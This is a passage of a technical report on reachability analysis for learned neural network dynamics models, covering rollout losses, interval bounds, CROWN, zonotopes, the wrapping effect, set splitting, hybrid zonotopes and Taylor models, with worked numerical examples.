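# Reachability-based verification and regularisation of learned dynamics models

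## Learned dynamics models and the sets of states they can reach

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to data, that predicts how a system will change. The system may be a quadrotor, a robot arm pushing a block, or a cloud of aerosol particles. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as position, orientation and velocity. An action is an input that a controller or planner chooses, such as a motor command. Engineers learn these models from recordings when they cannot write down the physics well enough, and use them to predict, plan, or train a controller in simulation.

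Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. It comes from formal verification, which aims to prove that a chip or a controller never enters a bad state. Its extension from discrete to continuous systems gained traction in the 1990s, according to *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021). Its application to neural networks that model the system is more recent, and *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2018) gave an early method.

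### Models, rollouts and training losses

In discrete time the model maps the current state and action to the next state:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(\hat{x}_t, u_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $t$ the step, and the hat marks a prediction. In continuous time the model gives the state's rate of change instead, $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, and a numerical solver adds up the changes to get a trajectory. When $f$ is a neural network, the continuous version is a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). Shen and Chou (2026) use both kinds on robots in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. Their planner uses a discrete-time model, and their low-level controller uses a continuous-time one, with each action held constant over a short control interval.

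To predict more than one step ahead, the user feeds the model's own output back in as the next input, which is called a rollout. Only the starting state is measured, so every prediction after the first depends on earlier predictions.

This matters for training, because there are two natural ways to score a model against a recorded trajectory $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_H$. The one-step loss gives the model the true state every time:

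$$L_{\text{one}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \| x_{t+1} - f(x_t, u_t) \|^2$$

The multi-step loss starts from $\hat{x}_0 = x_0$ and lets the rollout run:

$$L_{\text{multi}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} w_t \, \| x_{t+1} - f(\hat{x}_t, u_t) \|^2$$

The weights $w_t$ are optional; Shen and Chou let them grow with $t$ so that later errors count for more. The two formulas differ by a single hat, but only the multi-step loss exposes the model to its own errors, which can compound over a rollout. *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models* (2026) points out that this matters a lot when some variables are unmeasured, because an error in one of them may barely show after one step, then appear several steps later in the measured variables.

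The effect of training on rollouts rather than single steps varies widely. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a published model of a four-legged robot and trained it both ways. At 368 steps, the rollout-trained model had 5.9 times less error, and it did better on all ten recorded episodes when each was held out in turn. At a single step, the one-step model was slightly more accurate. The factor of 5.9 slightly overstates the rollout-trained model's advantage, because on the two held-out episodes Singh checked, the one-step model had drifted so far that predicting the training average would have been more accurate. The result also covers only one robot with one gait. *Learning Aerosol Coagulation Dynamics in Latent Space with a Scale-Covariant Neural ODE* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for a neural ODE modelling aerosol particles, with 4.54% error against 5.58% after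 48 simulated hours.

For linear systems, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* that one-step training gives the lowest multi-step error as data accumulate, provided the model sees the full state and has the right form. When part of the state is hidden, a third option, a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead, can have much less bias, though it needs more parameters and involves no rollout.

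### From one starting state to a set of them

A rollout starts from one state, and nobody knows the true state exactly. Sensors have noise, and an estimator has error. The usual way to express this is an initial set, the set of starting states considered possible. Most often it is a box of radius $\epsilon$ around the estimate:

$$X_0 = \{ x : \hat{x}_0 - \epsilon \le x \le \hat{x}_0 + \epsilon \}$$

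where the inequality holds for every coordinate separately. Now push the whole set through the model. With a fixed sequence of actions $u_0, u_1, \dots$, the reachable sets follow a simple recursion:

$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = \{ f(x, u_t) : x \in R_t \}$$

$R_t$ is the exact reachable set at step $t$: it contains every state the model can be in at that step, and no others. The sequence $R_0, R_1, \dots, R_H$ is the reachable tube. (Some writers, Althoff and colleagues among them, use the word for the union of these sets, which drops the information about when each state occurs.)

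Take the scalar model $x' = 0.9x + u$, where $x'$ is the next state. Suppose the estimate of the starting state is 1.0, good to within 0.1, and the planned actions are 0.2, 0 and −0.1. The initial set is the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. Since the model is linear and increasing in $x$, the ends of an interval go to the ends of the next one:

- Step 1: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.01 and 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.19.
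- Step 2: 0.9 × 1.01 = 0.909 and 0.9 × 1.19 = 1.071.
- Step 3: 0.9 × 0.909 − 0.1 = 0.718 and 0.9 × 1.071 − 0.1 = 0.864.

The width falls from 0.2 to 0.18, then 0.162, then 0.146, because each step multiplies it by 0.9. The actions shift the interval without changing its width. If the coefficient were 1.1, the width would grow by a tenth at every step.

### Too small or too large

That shortcut doesn't work for a neural network with a dozen inputs. Its largest output may come from a point in the middle of the input box, and the set of outputs the box produces can have curved boundaries. Xiang and colleagues call the exact reachable set of such a model extremely difficult to compute. Althoff and colleagues note that, for many classes of dynamical system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system reaches a given state. In practice, people therefore approximate the reachable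 set, and the approximation can be too large or too small.

One way to estimate the reachable set is to sample starting states from the initial set and simulate the model forward from each. Every endpoint is a state the model can reach, as *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) stresses, so the endpoints never overstate the reachable set. But a finite sample almost never includes the extreme cases, so the endpoints understate its extent.

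The other way is to compute an enclosure, or over-approximation, which is a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. A method is sound if the set it computes always contains every reachable state. Sound methods ensure this by rounding outward whenever they cannot be exact, so the set they compute is usually larger than the reachable set.

Both errors occur even in the scalar model. The table compares the exact sets with the states reached from three sampled starts (0.93, 1.02 and 1.06) and with a deliberately crude enclosure that rounds outward to the nearest tenth after every step.

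| Step | Range of three samples | Exact reachable set | Crude enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.930 to 1.060 | 0.900 to 1.100 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.037 to 1.154 | 1.010 to 1.190 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.933 to 1.039 | 0.909 to 1.071 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.740 to 0.835 | 0.718 to 0.864 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

By step 3 the samples cover about two thirds of the true width, while the enclosure is 1.37 times too wide. (The rounding error feeds into the next step, a mild version of what specialists call the wrapping effect.)

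Suppose that at step 3 any state of 0.85 or more is unsafe. A start at 1.09 ends at 0.857, which is unsafe, but all three samples stay below 0.85, so checking only the samples would miss the problem. The enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, so it does not show that the plan is safe. If the unsafe region begins at 0.95 instead, the enclosure misses it entirely. This proves that no reachable state is unsafe, because every reachable state lies inside the enclosure. Xiang and colleagues state this as a lemma for neural network models.

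If the unsafe region begins at 0.88, the plan is safe because the exact reachable set stops at 0.864, but the check fails because the enclosure extends to 0.9. A failed check therefore means that safety was not proven, not that the plan is unsafe. Showing that a model can go wrong requires a reachable bad state, and a single simulated trajectory that enters the unsafe region is enough. Robotics researchers call the search for such a trajectory falsification. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018) makes the same distinction for whole sets: sets that contain the reachable set can establish safety, and sets that lie inside it can establish violation.

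Drawing more samples works well enough in one dimension, but in many dimensions the extreme states lie in corners that random draws rarely reach. Suppose a model adds up twelve uncertain coordinates, each uniform within $\epsilon$ of its estimate. The sum can be as far as $12\epsilon$ from the centre, but its standard deviation is only $2\epsilon$, so even a large sample falls well short of the edge. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) found that naive sampling significantly underestimated the sets in its experiments, and reports that sampling becomes less accurate as the number of uncertain variables rises.

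Sampling methods have a different kind of guarantee. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) takes the convex hull of the endpoints (the smallest convex shape around them), pads it by a margin, and proves that the result converges to the padded hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples goes to infinity. With finitely many samples, some guarantees limit only how much probability or volume the estimate misses. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that an estimate can meet such a guarantee and still miss an entire thin or detached piece of the reachable set. Even 99.9% coverage is of little use if the missing piece is the one that touches the obstacle. Sampled endpoints alone err on the small side, but *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that their convex hull fills holes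 and joins separate parts, so it can include states the model cannot reach while leaving out states it can.

Sampling is still useful alongside a sound method, because it gives a lower bound on the size of the reachable set while the sound method gives an upper bound. Shen and Chou estimated how far the tip of a simulated ten-joint arm could spread, over 100 steps, from small errors in its joint velocities. A hundred thousand samples gave a horizontal width of 0.48. Their enclosure gave 0.84, which fell to 0.74 when they split the initial set into 512 pieces and bounded each one separately. The exact width is therefore between 0.48 and 0.74, a wide range that the samples alone would not have revealed.

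### Fixed actions, controllers and running the question backwards

So far the actions have been a fixed list, which is the right set-up for checking a plan or replaying the recorded actions of a training episode. It is also the easiest set-up, because the actions add no uncertainty.

In closed loop, a controller picks each action after seeing the state, so different starting states get different actions. Let the controller in the scalar example be $u = -0.4x$. Substituting it gives $x' = 0.5x$, and an initial width of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 after one step and 0.025 after three. Suppose the analyst instead bounds the controller separately first. For $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the action lies between −0.44 and −0.36. Combining the extremes of the two ranges gives a next state between 0.37 and 0.63, a width of 0.26 when the true width is 0.1. After three steps the bound is 0.44 wide, more than seventeen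 times too large, and it is growing while the real set shrinks. The bound is sound but too loose to be useful, because it pairs the action for $x = 1.1$ with the state $x = 0.9$, which never happens. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, attribute the looseness of some earlier methods to this step, and they tighten the bounds by keeping the action as a function of the measured state throughout.

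Backward reachability finds the starting states that lead to a given target set. Under the three actions above, solving the linear equation for $x$ shows that the states that end between 0.75 and 0.80 are those that start between about 0.944 and 1.012. If the target is a set of states to avoid, the states that lead to it should be avoided too. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that forward sets suit the verification of a system from a specific worst-case initial set, while backward sets show in general which states are safe for a robot to be in. When the system includes a neural network, backward sets generally can't be computed by reversing the forward calculation because, as Everett and colleagues explain, the network's weight matrices and activation functions generally have no inverse.

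From here on, this report focuses on forward reachability. It starts from the same point as a rollout and applies the same function in the same direction, so it is easy to use alongside a prediction loss.

### Two uses for an enclosure

The older use of reachability analysis is to check a model after training. An engineer fits the model, computes an enclosure of its reachable tube, and tests whether the enclosure overlaps an unsafe set. If it does not, the learned model provably avoids that set. How far this guarantee applies to the real system depends on the model error, which is the difference between the model's prediction and the system's actual behaviour. If the enclosure does overlap the unsafe set, the engineer has to retrain the model with little guidance on what to change.

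The newer use of enclosures is in training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the loss on whole output sets because ordinary losses are computed at only finitely many points. Shen and Chou apply the idea to dynamics models by adding to the multi-step prediction loss a term that grows with the size of the enclosure.

In the scalar example, such a term rewards lowering the coefficient $a$, because this always makes the sets smaller. The exact widths over three steps are $0.2a$, $0.2a^2$ and $0.2a^3$, which add up to 0.488 at $a = 0.9$ and 0.390 at $a = 0.8$. But if the real system has a coefficient of 0.9, lowering $a$ below that makes the model wrong. With no prediction loss, the optimiser would reduce $a$ to 0, where the model's next state does not depend on its current one and the reachable set has width zero.

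## Bounding a neural network model step by step in discrete time

To enclose the reachable tube of a discrete-time model, a verifier must bound the network's output over a whole set of inputs at every step of the horizon. Verifying a continuous-time model also requires Taylor models, because the numerical solver adds its own errors.

A standard network alternates between linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, and an activation function then acts on each resulting number separately. Most verification work uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

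Almost all the difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input may be positive or negative depending on the starting state. The others are easy to handle, because a ReLU whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged, and one whose input is always negative outputs 0. A known action adds a constant to $b$, and an uncertain one adds coordinates to the input box.

### Interval bound propagation

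The cheapest method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. Write the input box as a centre $c$ and a radius $r$ for each coordinate. A linear layer turns them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with every entry made positive. A ReLU turns the limits $l = c - r$ and $u = c + r$ into

$$l' = \max(0, l), \qquad u' = \max(0, u)$$

This method takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) proves that it is sound for ReLU dynamics models, meaning that for any box of states and any box of actions, the output box contains every possible next state.

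Here is a model small enough to work through by hand. The state has two coordinates, and the network has two ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$x_1' = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad x_2' = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2)$$

Suppose both coordinates start between −1 and 1. The inputs to the ReLUs then lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2. The interval method gives bounds of 0 to 2 for $x_1'$ and −1 to 1 for $x_2'$.

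The limits on $x_2'$ are exact, but the upper limit of 2 on $x_1'$ is too high, since $x_1'$ never exceeds 1. To reach 2, both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ would have to equal 2, which requires $x_2 = 1$ for the sum and $x_2 = -1$ for the difference. The interval method allows this because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same two inputs.

This is especially bad for models that predict the change in the state, $x' = x + g(x)$. The interval method adds the width of the range of $g$ to the width of the box around $x$, so the box can never shrink, even if every trajectory of the model settles to the same point. (Some architectures, such as mixed-monotone networks, avoid part of this problem by design.)

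### CROWN

CROWN, which dates from 2018, keeps track of the shared inputs. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. For an unstable ReLU with input between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, give the lines as

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

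The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line goes through the origin, and the user chooses its slope $\alpha$.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To get an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs are left. The result is a linear function $a \cdot x + d$ that is never below the output. Its largest value over a box with centre $c$ and radius $r$ is $a \cdot c + d + \sum_i |a_i| r_i$. Lower bounds work the same way with the lines swapped.

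In the small model $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the upper line is $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1$. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

$$x_1' \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + 1 \le 1.5$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which can't happen in the interval method. With $\alpha = 0$, the lower bound is 0. CROWN's range for $x_1'$ therefore has width 1.5, compared with 2 for the interval method and 1 for the exact range.

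The choice of $\alpha$ matters too. For $x_2'$, $\alpha = 0$ gives the exact upper limit of 1, while $\alpha = 1$ gives 1.5.

The upper line depends on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN has to bound the input of every unstable ReLU before it can bound the output. It does this with a separate backward pass for each layer, which makes it slower than the interval method on deep networks.

Chen and colleagues also describe two treatments of a ReLU that are tighter but need more computation. One keeps both lower lines, $0$ and $z$, which together with the upper line enclose the graph in a triangle. The verifier must then solve a linear program. The other adds a binary variable that records whether the ReLU is on or off. This is exact, but it turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, which can take exponentially long to solve.

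Existing software lets the user choose how long to spend tightening the bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, shows how to bound the next state of a network model from a box of current states. By default, the verifier refines its bounds for up to 360 seconds by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. With a limit of one iteration, it returns the plain CROWN bound. It can also return the coefficients of the linear bounds, which some controllers use as a linear approximation of the model.

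### The wrapping effect

The obvious way to bound many steps is to use each step's output box as the next step's input box. This is sound because each box contains every state the model can reach at that step. But the bounds can be extremely loose, even when each output box is the tightest possible for its input box.

Suppose a model rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and the initial set is an upright square of side 0.2 centred there. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has side $0.2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.283$. The next step rotates this whole box, so the smallest upright box around the result is larger by the same factor. After ten steps the side is 6.4, or 32 times the original, and the area is 1,024 times the original.

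The true set never changes size. After ten steps it has rotated 450 degrees, so it coincides with the initial square.

This growth, called the wrapping effect, comes only from putting the set into a new box at every step, since the example has no ReLUs and no model error. CROWN would do no better than the interval method here if the user boxed its output after each step. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, describe one-step-at-a-time analysis as fast but prone to this effect, and *ReachLipBnB* (2022) names it as a reason why useful guarantees are hard to get over long horizons or from large initial sets.

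The small ReLU model behaves the same way. After one step its exact reachable set is a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The model maps every point in this triangle to itself, so the reachable set stays the same at all later steps. The interval method puts the upper limit of $x_1$ at 2, then 3, then 4.5, and multiplies it by 1.5 at every later step.

### Zonotopes

One remedy is a shape that can rotate. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, called generators:

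$$Z = \left\{ c + \sum_i \xi_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1 \right\}$$

The square of side 0.2 is a zonotope with generators $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. A linear layer maps the centre to $Wc + b$ and each generator to $Wg_i$, with no rounding outward. In the rotation example the two generators rotate, and after ten steps the box around the zonotope still has side 0.2. The user needs a box only to read off the limits, and the calculation continues from the zonotope, so the box does not loosen later bounds.

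ReLUs bring the error back. A zonotope can't bend, so the ReLU's graph has to fit inside a strip between two parallel lines. The narrowest such strip comes from setting the slope $\alpha$ in the bounds above to $u/(u-l)$, the slope of the upper line. Every output of an unstable ReLU then has the form

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\, \xi_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \quad \mu = -\frac{\lambda l}{2}$$

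for some $\xi_{\text{new}}$ between −1 and 1. The old generators shrink by the factor $\lambda$ in this coordinate, and the ReLU adds one new generator of length $\mu$. The true gap between the ReLU and the middle of the strip is determined by $z$. The zonotope treats it as a free choice, so the set it describes is larger than the real one.

For the small model, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5, and propagating the generators gives a range for $x_1'$ from −0.5 to 1.5. This is as wide as the interval method's range, and because the lower edge of the strip dips below zero, it includes negative values that the model can't produce. The zonotope is therefore no improvement over one step, but after three steps its width is still 2, while the interval method's has grown to 4.5. The zonotope stays narrower because its generators preserve how each coordinate depends on the starting state.

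A model with 200 ReLUs can add up to 200 generators at every step, so over a long horizon the software has to merge the smaller ones into a box, and each merge brings back a little wrapping.

### One step at a time or several at once

CROWN can also avoid the boxes between steps by bounding several steps at once. Three steps of the same network, placed end to end, form one network three times as deep, which CROWN can bound directly from the initial set. Chen and colleagues call this one-shot analysis and call the step-by-step version recursive. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses the terms symbolic and concrete for the same distinction.

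In the small model, the formulas for $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ add up to $h_1$, so the first ReLU's input at the second step is $h_1$. Since $h_1$ is itself the output of a ReLU, it is never negative, so the second-step ReLU is stable and adds no error. The same holds for the other ReLU and for every later step, so the joint bound on $x_1$ stays at 1.5.

The recursive calculation starts its second step from the box in which $x_1$ runs from 0 to 1.5 and $x_2$ from −1 to 1. This box contains the point $(0, -1)$, where $x_1 + x_2$ is negative. The model never reaches that point, but the calculation uses the whole box, so it treats the ReLU as unstable again and the bound grows. The table gives the range of $x_1$ for all the methods, with $\alpha = 0$ for CROWN.

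| Step | Exact | Interval | CROWN, one step at a time | CROWN, all steps jointly | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.50 | 0 to 1.50 | −0.50 to 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1.79 | 0 to 1.50 | −0.33 to 1.67 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4.5 | 0 to 2.15 | 0 to 1.50 | −0.25 to 1.75 |

Joint analysis works better on this model than it would on most networks, where later ReLUs are unstable too. Unrolling makes no difference to the interval method, which computes a new box after every layer anyway.

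Joint analysis can give looser bounds than going step by step, even though it uses more information. Chen and colleagues showed this in a 2023 paper at the robotics conference ICRA. They trained a ReLU network to imitate a two-dimensional oscillator and bounded it with two versions of linear bound propagation. Joint analysis was tighter with the backward version described above, but looser with a forward version, which carries the linear bounds from the input towards the output.

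They then prove that joint analysis is never looser than recursive analysis if the verifier solves an optimisation problem in which each layer has its own constraints and layers share no auxiliary variables. Mixed-integer, linear-programming and backward CROWN-style methods all meet this condition.

The proof uses the fact that each face of the intermediate box comes from its own worst-case trajectory. The next step can therefore start from a corner where several faces meet, even if no single trajectory goes there. In the joint problem, all the intermediate values must come from one trajectory, so the set of possibilities is smaller and the worst case can't be worse. The theorem doesn't cover the forward version because the researchers could not identify any such optimisation problem behind it.

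Their experiment with a cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole, shows how much this matters in practice. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs to predict the cart-pole's four state coordinates 0.05 seconds ahead under a fixed controller, and bounded its predictions by linear programming. The recursive boxes became too large to be useful within 8 steps, while the joint bounds were still informative after 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. But joint analysis took 161.3 seconds of solver time for the first 8 steps alone, compared with 3.1 seconds for recursive analysis.

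Unrolling can't make up for a method that is too loose to begin with. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used a model made of a linear part plus a small network, with another network as the controller and a bounded disturbance at every step. They computed the bounds with backward propagation, which takes less computation. The joint bounds were again tighter, but both versions became too loose after three steps.

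Another way to reduce the loss is to keep the intermediate sets but describe them more tightly. On the oscillator, replacing four-sided boxes with eight-sided shapes narrowed the gap between recursive and joint analysis. In higher dimensions, no good general method is known for choosing the extra sides, and each added side requires solving another optimisation problem.

Chen and colleagues recommend unrolling as many steps as time and memory allow. Sidrane and Tumova automate this choice with an algorithm that first runs joint calculations from the initial set over one step, then two, then three, until it estimates that a longer one would exceed the time budget. It then jumps ahead in blocks of roughly the longest length the budget allows, starting each block from the box at the end of the previous one. It runs the long calculations first because early errors have the most steps left to grow.

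The tests of the algorithm used systems with known equations and network controllers rather than learned dynamics models, but the same trade-off applies. For a car with a 100-neuron controller, computing one-step boxes took 10.3 seconds, and their total volume was 37.7 times that of boxes drawn around a million simulated trajectories. An earlier hand-tuned mixture of short and long calculations reduced the ratio to 4.90 in 400 seconds. The automatic version reduced it to 3.89 in 117 seconds. Measured by side length instead of volume, the three ratios were 1.88, 1.31 and 1.28. These are much smaller because volume multiplies the excess in every coordinate.

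The researchers picked these runs from a range of time budgets because the runs beat the hand-tuned version on both error and time, so the comparison favours the method. The method is a heuristic, and a larger budget doesn't guarantee tighter sets.

### Splitting the initial set

All the relaxations get tighter when the input box gets smaller, because fewer ReLUs are unstable and the lines fit the remaining unstable ones more closely. So a verifier can cut the initial set into pieces, bound each piece separately and take the union of the results. This is sound because every starting state lies in one of the pieces.

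For the small model, CROWN's one-step upper bound on $x_1'$ is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Cutting the square into quarters lowers the bound to 1.25, and cutting it into sixteen lowers it to 1.125. Halving the side of the pieces halves the excess but quadruples the number of pieces.

Splitting is worthwhile in two dimensions, but with twelve state coordinates, as in a typical quadrotor model, halving every coordinate gives 4,096 pieces and halving them all again gives almost 17 million. Sidrane and Tumova say of grids in general that the bounds may be too loose to use without splitting, but that the computation needed for a fine grid grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

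The best-known early numerical results come from Everett and colleagues, who in 2021 compared six methods on a double integrator, a point mass whose state is its position and velocity. They knew the equations of motion exactly, and only the controller was a neural network. In their comparison, a lower error means a tighter reachable set.

| Method | Runtime (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN on the controller, dynamics handled separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
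| Interval method with guided splitting, dynamics handled separately | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP (linear bounds, controller and dynamics together) | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, initial set in 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP (semidefinite programming) | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with splitting | 670.26 | 12 |

Reach-LP also uses CROWN's linear bounds, but it keeps each action tied to its state, whereas in the earlier closed-loop example the two were treated separately. This change alone gives the largest gain, reducing the error about 400-fold with a slightly shorter runtime.

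Splitting then reduces Reach-LP's error by a further factor of 47, for about 15 times the runtime. With splitting, Reach-LP is six times tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP, which uses a more powerful kind of optimisation, and about 160 times faster. (Everett and colleagues put the unsplit Reach-LP at 4,000 times the speed of Reach-SDP, but the runtimes they list give about 2,500.) So on this problem, running a crude method many times on small pieces worked better than running a refined one once. However, the double integrator has only two state coordinates, which makes it about the most favourable case for splitting.

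A grid also wastes effort on pieces that don't affect the final limits. Everett and colleagues therefore adapted a greedy scheme that simulates a batch of random starting states and draws a box around the results at each step. It then repeatedly halves the piece whose bound extends furthest beyond this box. Pieces whose bounds already lie inside the box need no more work, since refining them couldn't shrink the overall enclosure. The scheme helps a great deal when a few pieces cause most of the looseness, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth in the worst case.

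### Exact sets and hybrid zonotopes

A verifier can split on the ReLUs instead of the state. Once every unstable ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and its reachable set is easy to compute exactly. The small model has two unstable ReLUs at the first step, and their four on/off combinations together produce the triangle described earlier. The amount of computation now depends on the number of unstable ReLUs and not directly on the number of state coordinates.

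Hybrid zonotopes store all these cases in one object. They add to an ordinary zonotope linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy and binary generators, whose coefficients can only be −1 or 1. The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight segments, and a binary coefficient can select one of them. A hybrid zonotope can therefore represent the graph exactly, and it can be non-convex or consist of separate parts.

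Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply them to recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. They use one recurrent network to model the system and another to control it. The hidden state makes layer-by-layer methods awkward because each layer depends on both the layer below it and its own value one step earlier, which are correlated.

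Their method links the two by requiring that both come from the same starting state. It builds the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to after a given number of steps. The end states of the pairs that start in the initial set form the forward reachable set, and the starting states of the pairs that end in a target form the backward reachable set.

Each unstable ReLU adds four ordinary generators, one binary generator and three equations. The description of the set therefore grows linearly with the number of unstable ReLUs, but $N$ binary generators can represent up to $2^N$ separate pieces. To check whether the set intersects an unsafe region, the verifier has to solve a mixed-integer program for every step, which takes time exponential in $N$ in the worst case.

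The exact method still uses bounds that are quick to compute. The algorithm needs limits on each ReLU's input to tell which ReLUs are unstable, and computing these limits exactly would take two mixed-integer programs per neuron. Zhang and Xu use CROWN instead. If its limits are too wide, the algorithm treats some stable ReLUs as unstable, which makes the representation of the set more complicated, but the set is still exact.

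When computing the exact set takes too much computation, the user can cap the number of binary generators. The algorithm scores each unstable ReLU by the area of the triangle that would replace its graph, $-lu/2$, where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds on its input. It ranks the ReLUs across all layers and time steps, keeps the highest-scoring ones exact and relaxes the rest to triangles. Raising the cap never makes the enclosure larger, and the result is exact once the cap reaches the number of unstable ReLUs.

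The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, and uses a recurrent network of 4 units for the carts and one of 8 units for the controller. Over five states, the number of unstable ReLUs rose from 3 at the second state to 5, 6 and then 9 at the fifth. Nine binary generators therefore gave the exact sets, and limiting them to two gave visibly larger enclosures.

Nine unstable ReLUs allow at most 512 combinations, which is manageable. The cart-pole network that Chen and colleagues bounded for 30 steps has 200 ReLUs, or 6,000 when unrolled over those steps. If just 1% were unstable, there would be 60 binary generators and about $10^{18}$ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the rapid growth in combinations is why exact methods have so far suited small networks and short horizons.

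## Bounding continuous-time models with Taylor models

All the methods so far bound a model that jumps from one time point to the next. In continuous time, the state is also defined between those points, so an enclosure has to hold there too. Suppose a robot's position follows $\sin(\pi t)$, with $t$ in seconds. The position is 0 at every whole second, so a tube computed only at whole seconds would miss a collision with an obstacle at position 1 after half a second.

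The numerical solver adds another difficulty, because it advances the state in small steps and each step introduces a small error. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, avoid this by treating the solver's step formula as the model. Discrete-time methods then apply, but the resulting proof covers the simulator's output and not the differential equation. To cover the equation at the time points, the verifier must bound the solver's error at each step and add that bound to the set. With the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, this error shrinks with the fifth power of the step size, so it is usually tiny, but a proof still has to include a bound on it. Covering the times between these points requires a further enclosure.

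The simplest sound method uses intervals. Suppose $\dot{x} = -x$, with $x$ starting between 0.9 and 1.1, and the time step is 0.1. The exact solution is $x_0 e^{-t}$, so the set of possible states shrinks to between 0.8144 and 0.9953. The interval method bounds the state between 0.79 and 1.1 during the step, so its rate of change lies between −1.1 and −0.79. Adding a tenth of these rates to the starting interval gives 0.79 to 1.021.

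This interval is 28% wider than the exact set. As with discrete-time models that predict a change in the state, the interval can only grow. In this example, it grows because the method lets the state 0.9 fall at the rate for 1.1. More refined versions apply interval arithmetic to a longer Taylor expansion in time, but Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, call this approach too coarse to be useful on its own for verification.

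### Taylor models

A Taylor model keeps the starting state as a symbol. It consists of a polynomial $p$ and an interval $I$ such that

$$x(x_0, t) - p(x_0, t) \in I \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and } 0 \le t \le h$$

Here $x(x_0, t)$ is the exact solution that starts at $x_0$, and $h$ is the length of the step. The polynomial describes how the state depends on its starting point and on time, and the interval bounds the polynomial's error. If the polynomial is linear in $x_0$ and the initial set is a box, the enclosing set at each time is a zonotope. Adding squares and products of the components of $x_0$ allows the set to be curved.

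Software can add, multiply, compose and integrate Taylor models, as *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) explains. For example, multiplying $p + I$ by $q + J$ gives the polynomial $pq$ and an interval that covers $pJ + qI + IJ$. The polynomials get longer with every multiplication, so the software moves terms with small coefficients into the interval.

### One step of a flowpipe

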